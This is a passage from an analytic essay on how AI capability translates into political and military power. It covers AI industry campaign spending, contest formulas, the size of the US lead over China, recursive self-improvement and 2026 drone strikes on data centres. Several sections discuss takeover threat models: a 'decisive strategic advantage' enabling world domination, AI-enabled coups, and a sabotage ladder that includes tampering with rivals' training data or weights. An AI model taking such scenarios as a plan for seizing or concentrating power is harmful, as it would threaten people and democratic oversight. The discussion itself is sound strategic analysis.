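These results, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its losing candidates included Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for Senate in heavily Republican South Carolina. Leading the Future and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

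Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, won a seat in the House with help from Public First.

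Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that they will support the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Musk's experience suggests that far more money might not have helped. He spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly all the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

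The networks may get more for their money by blocking laws than by passing them. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, so opponents can stop it at any one of these steps. Some lawmakers may also not propose a bill because they fear an expensive campaign against them, an effect that a count of election wins would not capture.

### Lobbying, staff and dependence

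Lobbying costs much less than campaigning. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI about $3 million. Personal access can matter more than money spent on lobbying. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to Trump in person for selling chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 there in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue for the US government. Trump had his own reasons to want a deal with Beijing, so it is uncertain how much Huang influenced the decision.

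People also move between the companies and government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI. Such moves give companies contacts and an understanding of how officials think, and give governments expertise they lack, but the moves alone are weak evidence that companies influenced any particular decision.

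Companies can also try to make officials depend on their products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. A supplier can raise the price once staff have built their work around its product, but having three similar offers makes it easier for an agency to switch suppliers.

A company has leverage over a government only if it provides a service that officials can't replace in time. In 2022 Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no substitute and could not force him to help. No AI developer has shown comparable leverage over a government. The Pentagon found Claude hard to replace but still did not accept Anthropic's limits. The Commerce Department took Fable offline within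 hours.

### How the four routes compare

| Route | What it depends on most | What the best model adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading individuals | People willing to talk | Probably little | Scarce attention, fading effects and rivals |
| Setting defaults | Number of users | Indirect help, by attracting users | Suspicion, and answers that mirror each user |
| Surveillance | Access to data and power to act on it | Fewer false alarms | Courts and the staff needed to follow up |
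| Leverage over officials | Money, or a lack of substitutes | A lot, but only while nobody has a close equal | Voters, rival donors and the state's legal power |

Surveillance is probably the most reliable way to turn AI capability into power, but mainly for governments that can already arrest people. Companies' strongest route to influence is through defaults, because a small change in an answer reaches hundreds of millions of people at almost no extra cost. Google has this power through its search engine, whether or not its model is the best. Campaign money is even less specific to AI, since the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million in the same elections, more than both AI networks combined.

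Of the routes to influence, leverage over officials is the one where having the best model could matter most. An agency that relies on a model to defend its networks would find it hard to refuse the developer's demands if every alternative were much worse. If another company sells a model that is nearly as good, the agency can switch to it and accept slightly weaker performance.

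## What the best system is worth when rivals have the second best

The value of a lead in AI depends on whether the user has an opponent. A government agency can often make do with the second-best model, but an air force with slightly worse aircraft than its enemy may lose the war.

### Absolute uses and contests

The result of an absolute use depends only on how good the user's own system is, while the result of a contest depends on how that system compares with the opponent's. An analyst can tell which kind a use is by asking what the user would lose if a rival's system improved and the user's own stayed the same.

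| Use | What the user loses if a rival's system improves | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans | Nothing | Absolute |
| Processing benefit claims | Nothing, unless claimants use AI to cheat | Mostly absolute |
| Attacking or defending networks | Secrets, or access to its target | Contest |
| Trading shares | Profits that the rival takes first | Contest |
| Designing weapons | Military advantage, once the rival has built its new weapons | Slow contest |

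A hospital whose model finds 95 per cent of tumours would gain from one that finds 97 per cent, but its patients are not harmed if a foreign hospital already has the better model. The companies that sell such models do compete with each other, though, because the hospital will probably buy only one.

In share trading, a tiny lead can be enough to win. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange and found that traders raced for the same opportunity about once a minute in each of the largest companies' shares. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

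### A formula for contests

Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, a and b are the two sides' capabilities, and m is how decisive a difference in capability is. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. As m grows, the more capable side wins more often.

| Leader's capability relative to its rival's | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
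|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 62% | 72% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 88% | 98% |

Repetition makes a contest more decisive. Suppose the leader is 1.5 times as capable, m is 1 in each round, and the side that wins most of 101 independent rounds wins the contest. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning each round but a 98 per cent chance of winning the contest, the same as in a single round with m = 10. A long campaign of small cyberattacks might therefore favour the better side more than a single large attack would.

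Anyone with a record of past contests can estimate m:

m = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(a / b)

If a side that was 1.5 times as capable won 15 contests out of 20, the estimate of m would be about 2.7. But 20 contests are so few that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 5. States rarely fight even 20 comparable contests, they hide many of the results, and their opponents change tactics between contests.

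The estimate of m also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If an analyst squares every capability score, a lead of 1.5 times becomes 2.25 times and the estimate of m halves. Ratios of scores are meaningless on benchmark indices with no natural zero. The formula is still useful for exposing assumptions. For example, someone who expects a small lead in AI to decide a war must think m is very high.

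### Many weaker copies against a few stronger ones

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that economic power will depend on both the capability of a country's AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. Clancy and Naugle put more weight on quality. They compare AI with air power, where they say a small fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones.

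AI models differ from aircraft because a weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness by trying again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a strong model finds a usable software flaw in 30 per cent of its attempts and a weak one in 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the strong model needs nine attempts and the weak one 59. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the weak model's owner can make up the difference with seven times as many chips.

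In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed that a weaker model could outperform stronger ones on a set of programming problems by making many attempts at each. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time, from stronger models, was 43 per cent. The method worked because solutions could be checked with automatic tests. On tasks without such tests, the usual ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

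Extra attempts also help less when failures have a cost. If each failed attack has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of success is

q / (q + 0.1 × (1 − q))

That gives the strong model an 81 per cent chance and the weak one 34 per cent, however many chips its owner has. If the weak model cannot do a task at all, running more copies of it does not help.

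A company with many chips and the second-best model can therefore beat a smaller developer with the best model by using more inference compute. This helps China little against the United States, which has both more chips and better models.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI far more intelligent than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes less time than the second project needs to catch up with the first, the leader will finish the transition before any other project starts it, and could then stop the others from following.

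Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI did AI research without people, progress might become ten times faster. A developer with a seven-month lead would then make 70 months of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival reached the same starting point. The calculation assumes that the rival neither steals the model nor learns anything from it in the meantime.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that innovation usually consists of many small improvements by different companies, so no team gets far ahead of the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects rapid but continuous progress. In his view, before anyone builds an AI that could overwhelm the world, others will already be using slightly weaker ones, including for defence. And even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for factories to build the weapons it designed.

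Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to world domination. If a rival can still launch 100 warheads after a surprise attack, a defence that stops each one with 99 per cent probability has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to stop each one with 99.9 per cent probability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence work, but they have no evidence that it can.

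They distinguish such a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could defeat its rivals in most other ways but not disarm them. For example, it might be able to destroy a rival's power grid and other critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. Subnuclear dominance seems much easier to achieve, but the leader would still have to avoid pushing a nuclear-armed rival too far.

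### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack a project that seems likely to produce a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could escalate in five steps:

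1. Its spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, weights or chip factories, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Its armed forces strike the data centres.
5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the target could protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what would provoke each step, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary commercial services alone.

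*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes such a regime as a possible default, though with less confidence that the penalties would be large enough to deter anyone. Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that states cannot observe one another's AI progress well enough, since a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no trace visible to satellites. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the start of automated AI research is a poor trigger, because it is hard to detect and could leave too little time to respond.

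A rough calculation shows why timing is difficult. Attacking is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise achieve dominance, s is the chance that sabotage prevents it, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If L is ten times C and sabotage has an even chance of working, an attack is worthwhile once p exceeds 20 per cent. Early in a project p is low, so the threat isn't credible. By the time p is high, the developer may have copied the weights to other sites, and destroying one data centre would no longer stop it.

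Defenders of MAIM can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter a government even if the sabotage isn't certain to succeed. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a rival has even a one-in-three chance of wrecking. But the threat could also encourage that government to hide the project or finish it sooner.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. AWS at first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Six months later it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian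 strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

Iran also threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but Clancy and Naugle write that it did not carry out the threat. The Emirati government is considering dispersed and underground sites for a major AI project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An underground site would be a practical test of Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about such data centres.

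Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October, according to The Siasat Daily's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres disrupt key services*. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex and one to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. The fifth served the social network VKontakte. One of the Yandex sites housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but the drones hit three in four days. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years, though the companies disclosed little about the damage.

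The effect of the drone strikes on Russian AI is uncertain. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) treats the Sberbank strike as a serious blow, but Mint's *Decoded* reports that the site was still under construction, so it may have held few working chips. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, which are several years old but hard for Russia to replace. The industry was short of chips and electricity before the attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

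Russia has attacked Ukrainian data centres too. The telecommunications company Datagroup said that a ballistic missile had destroyed all the equipment at one of its sites on 19 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

These attacks are strong evidence that drones and missiles can put a data centre out of action for months, but weak evidence for MAIM, because the attackers were already at war and were not trying to stop a project close to superhuman AI. Attacking a data centre in the United States or China would carry a much greater risk of nuclear war. However, a frontier training project might recover more slowly than AWS's customers did because, as Mint notes, small, scattered sites cannot replace the large clusters that training needs.

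### Choices for states without a frontier developer

Only the United States and China have enough specialists, energy and money to build and run frontier AI without anyone else's permission, according to Tugendhat and Ahlberg in *The Two Empires of AI*. Tugendhat is a former British security minister, and Ahlberg co-founded the intelligence company Recorded Future. They point out that Google DeepMind is based in London but would be subject to American export controls in a crisis. Other states have four main choices, which they can combine.

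| Choice | What the state gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rent the best model | The highest quality, with little investment | Control over access, and some secrecy |
| Run an open-weight model | A model that no foreign developer can switch off | Some months of progress, and control over the next version |
| Pool resources with other states | A larger budget and more chips | Speed, and sole command |
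| Specialise | Bargaining power, or an advantage in a narrow field | Its own general-purpose model |

Renting a model is risky because the supplier's government can cut off access. When Washington barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign users had no say in the decision, whether they were a European hospital or a hostile army. According to an opinion article in Mint, the order was a sign that the United States now treats AI models, as well as chips, as strategic assets. Renting also gives a state no lead over a rival that can rent the same model, though it keeps the state from falling behind.

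An open-weight model is usually enough for uses that don't require a better system than rivals have, since the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. The state should check the model for hidden flaws. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the model will fall further behind each year.

Pooling resources has worked for other expensive technologies, but slowly. European governments approved their satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 to avoid depending on the American GPS, and it began offering services in 2016. A 14-year delay would be far too long in AI. The partners would also have to agree in advance who can use the model in a war and who can switch it off.

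A state can make itself hard to replace by specialising, as the Netherlands has with ASML's lithography machines and South Korea has with memory chips. It can then trade access to its products for access to models. But American pressure on the Dutch over ASML suggests that a small state may not be free to use this leverage as it likes. A state can also build narrow AI systems from data that nobody else has.

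Most states would probably do best to use open-weight models for hospitals and public administration, and to rent the best model for cyber defence. Cyber defence is a contest, so a few months' lag could matter, but a sudden cut-off would also do the most damage there. A government that rents should therefore keep a weaker model running on its own machines and regularly practise using it to defend its networks.

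## Whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks

The American lead in AI over China has averaged about seven months since 2023, but a government can't use that average to predict the lead in 2030. The future lead depends on whether being ahead speeds up the leader more than being behind helps its rivals catch up.

### Forces that widen and narrow a lead

| Force | Usual effect on the lead | How it works | Main limit |
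|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeding up AI research | Widens | The leader's researchers have better models to work with | Rivals can often rent the same models |
| Revenue | Widens | Better models earn more, which buys more chips | New chips and power take time to arrive |
| User feedback | Widens | More users reveal more of a model's failures | Returns diminish |
| Talent | Widens | Researchers go where the pay and computing power are best | They also leave |
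| Published ideas | Narrows | Anyone can use a published method | Leaders now publish less |
| Copying | Narrows | Followers distil models or work out how they were built | It can't carry a follower past the leader |
| Staff moves | Narrows | People take methods with them | Leaders hire from followers too |
| Falling costs | Narrows | Matching an old model takes less compute each year | The leader's costs fall as well |
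| Limits on compute | Narrows | The leader runs short of chips, power or money | Rivals may run short first |

A factor changes the size of a lead only if it helps one side more than the other. Epoch AI applied this test to leading developers and those with about a tenth as much compute. It found that the leaders probably have an advantage in talent, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

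New AI methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their models.

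Falling costs guarantee only that followers will reach the leader's old position, and by then the leader has usually moved on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models after a lag of a year or less.

### A simple model of the gap

An equation can show how these forces combine:

dG/dt = s + (k − c)G

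G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and dG/dt is how much it changes per year. s is any advantage that doesn't depend on the gap, such as a larger supply of chips. Feedback, k, is how much each unit of lead adds to the leader's yearly gain, for example through better research tools. Catch-up, c, is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by copying and learning.

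If c is larger than k, the gap settles at s / (c − k). With the illustrative values s = 0.4, k = 0.3 and c = 0.8, it settles at 0.8. At that point the leader gains 0.64 a year from its outside advantage and feedback together, and the follower recovers the same amount.

| Case | s | k | c | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half as much outside advantage again | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
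| Stronger feedback | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Less copying | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feedback above catch-up | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Nowhere; it keeps growing |

In the last case, a gap that starts at 0.8 reaches 1.3 after one year, 3.9 after five and 9 after ten. In the first case, a sudden breakthrough would enlarge the gap temporarily, and half of the extra lead would disappear in about 17 months.

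The equation covers only two competitors and treats s, k and c as constants, although all three change as companies hire, buy chips and tighten security. It is mainly useful for distinguishing a large lead from a growing one, since a leader with many more chips can stay far ahead without its lead growing.

### Turnover at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, for 98 days.

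The top model changed more often than the leading company did. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in first place, and GPT-5 Pro later replaced GPT-5 with a score less than half a point higher. In Epoch's table, OpenAI had the top model from 7 August 2025 until the data end in June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. In an earlier edition of the scores, Google led for another two weeks in early 2026.

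Even so, OpenAI's lead did not grow. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. The leading American developers have evidently caught up with one another quickly enough to stop any one company's lead from growing.

### How far behind the followers are

The size of a lag depends heavily on the test. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and several groups worked out which earlier closed model it matched. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared them on hacking and on a broader set of abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The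 last row below uses the scores in Epoch's table.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
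| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

Trends in the lag are meaningful only within one series of tests. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, or about seven index points, from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The lag therefore widened slightly, if at all.

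The four-month figure is also a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model must instead have a higher best-estimate score, the lag is six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers train them more heavily for the public ones.

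AISI found that open models lagged 4–7 months behind in hacking, a shorter lag than it had measured in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6–7 months on its own cyber index, using the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so the higher estimate doesn't prove that the gap widened again. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

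Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a few benchmarks can mislead about the size of a lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when the British and American institutes tested K3 on offensive hacking, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. K3's general scores therefore did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking.

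### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures time, and the gap in capability also depends on how fast the leader is improving:

gap in capability ≈ lag × rate of progress

If the leader gains 15 index points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7.5 points. If the leader's progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles to 15 points.

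A steady lag can matter more over time, even if scores on an index rise at a constant pace. Suppose the longest task a model can reliably finish doubles every four months, and the follower is four months behind. At first the leader's model can do one-hour tasks and the follower's can do half-hour tasks. Two years later, the leader's can do 64-hour tasks and the follower's can do 32-hour tasks.

The leader's AI can still complete tasks twice as long as its rival's can, so if task length measures capability, Tullock's contest formula gives the leader the same chance of winning as before. But only the leader can now automate a job that takes a person a full working week. Whether to compare the ratio of task lengths or the jobs each side can automate depends on what the AI is used for.

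Published lags also measure only how long open models took to match past closed models. In yaroslavvb's comparison, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model's score of 51 after 3.4 months. By the time it did, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to reach that score.

A follower can still become dangerous while behind. When developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack those users, even if a better American model exists. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

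### Models that developers keep to themselves

Public rankings miss unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the measured lag too short. Its table lists an early version of Mythos Preview, for example, but gives it no score.

The correction is simple if both sides' delays are known:

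true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a follower releases a comparable model seven months after the leader, but the leader had used its model privately for three months before release and the follower for only one, the true lag is nine months. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out. Developers seldom say when they started using a model internally, so outsiders have to guess, as ChinaTalk did when it added two months to the American lead.

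A private model can also strengthen feedback, because only the leader's own researchers can use it to write code and plan experiments. Once the model is on sale, a rival's engineers can use it too, unless the leader manages to keep them out.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. These findings are compatible, because faster coding helps little if researchers are waiting for chips or deciding what to try next.

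Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such progress would accelerate without any more staff or chips. Their basic model adds two feedback loops:

total feedback = a + (b × d)

Here a is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic improvement when algorithms become 1 per cent better. It is usually below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. In the second loop, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes models d per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by b per cent.

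The growth rate falls as technology advances if the total is below 1, stays constant if the total is exactly 1, and rises if it is above 1. For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. Raising b to 1 brings the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers suggest a rise of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they see signs that the 9 per cent figure is rising.

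The threshold of 1 applies to AI progress as a whole, so it doesn't determine whether one developer will extend its lead over another. A leader with better research tools than its rivals can gain on them even when the overall figure is below 1. If everyone has the same tools, the figure can be above 1 without any change in who is ahead.

The 9 per cent figure still gives a rough idea of how much a developer gains from a private model. If the gain compounds with each point, a developer whose internal model is three points better than anything its rivals can use would have research productivity about 30 per cent higher. An eight-point advantage, as large as the open-weight gap, would roughly double it. These estimates are generous because they ignore any shortage of chips for experiments.

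An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at optimising other AI systems without improving as quickly at most economically useful work. A developer's lead in optimising AI could then grow without adding much to its wealth or military strength.

### Software growth and the compute objection

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, model what might happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their central quantity, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

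If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, because better software also means more AI researchers can run on the same chips:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the previous one if r is 1.2, and 19 per cent more if r is 0.8. In a second paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

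The main objection is that AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Experiments already take most of AI developers' compute, according to Epoch AI. If research effort and compute are equally important, the most that unlimited effort can speed up research with a fixed stock of chips is

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between effort and compute. At σ = 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast. At σ = 5/6 it could go up to 32 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results leave open which figure is closer to the truth. Defenders of Forethought's view can reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, which would raise the limit as research advances.

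A shortage of compute weakens the feedback that widens a lead, because the leader's AI researchers have to wait for experiments. But it also makes a larger stock of chips more valuable, so a leader that already has the most chips may stay ahead. The lead would shrink if limits on electricity or capital stopped the leader from adding compute while its rivals continued to add it.

### Which case the evidence fits

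The public record up to late 2026 fits the view that followers' ability to catch up outweighs the leaders' ability to use their lead to extend it. The time by which followers lag has fluctuated without a clear upward trend, although the leaders have had more chips and better models throughout. Epoch AI judged in April that the benefits of AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap could widen even if the ratio of leaders' chips to followers' chips stays the same.

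It would be hard to recognise a runaway lead early. Suppose one unit in the simple model is ten index points, so the gap starts at eight points. If the feedback strength, k, suddenly rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the gap would eventually settle at 20 points. If k rose to 0.9, the gap would keep growing. After six months the gap would be 9.1 points in the first case and 10.5 in the second, both within the error of Epoch's current estimate. After two years the gaps would be 12 and 19 points, which are much easier to tell apart.

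Developers' choices could also affect whether a lead grows or shrinks. A company that stops selling its best model strengthens the feedback that widens its lead and makes it harder for rivals to catch up, though it then has less revenue to spend on chips. Public rankings would change little at first, so outsiders would get early warning only if developers disclosed how capable their internal models are and when they began using them.

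## Whether power comes down to directing the most capable systems

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The reduction thesis, a more careful version of this idea, is that as AI improves, land, money, armies and public office will matter only as ways of gaining and keeping control of the most capable systems.

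### The argument and who defends it

The thesis rests on four premises:

1. AI systems can replace people in production, armed force and administration.
2. More compute gives its holder more capable systems, or more copies of them.
3. The systems obey whoever directs them.
4. Nothing else stays scarce enough for its owners to bargain with.

If all four are true, a person who directs the best systems needs nobody else's cooperation, and only a rival with similar systems could resist.

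Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) comes closest to defending the whole argument, though as a warning about future AI. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help, and that advanced AI could let a head of state or a chief executive do without them. IAPS supports the premise about compute, and expects that people may be able to turn chips directly into many kinds of mental work over the coming decades.

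*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that AI that replaces labour will entrench whoever already owns factories, data centres and money. This differs from the reduction thesis if the best systems are for sale, because an investor who has never run an AI company could rent as much AI work as he can afford, so power would depend on wealth. Power would depend on directing the systems only if developers kept the best ones for themselves.

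### Replacing workers, soldiers and officials

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run one to ten billion copies of such AI. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, and nobody knows whether that will be true by 2030. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 with mass production, though no robot can yet match people at most manual jobs.

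Production is hard to automate completely because one missing step can hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps weak links. In their model, explosive growth takes decades to arrive even if machines eventually do every task.

Taking power by force may need much less automation than running an economy. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a partly automated army might be enough. Weak links also make an economy easy to damage. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. Someone may therefore be able to use AI to coerce an economy before AI can run one. A ruler who seized power at that stage would still depend on workers who could strike.

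### Whether compute decides

There is strong evidence that more compute produces better models, but it is less clear how far AI progress depends on adding chips. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. One is 2.58, which would mean researchers can make up for missing chips, and the other is about zero, which would mean they can't.

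If AI research can't speed up much without more chips, chip owners have more control over progress, but a sudden, decisive lead is less likely. If it can, the reverse is true. Someone who expects both tight control through chips and a runaway lead from AI research has to explain how both could happen.

### Whom the systems obey

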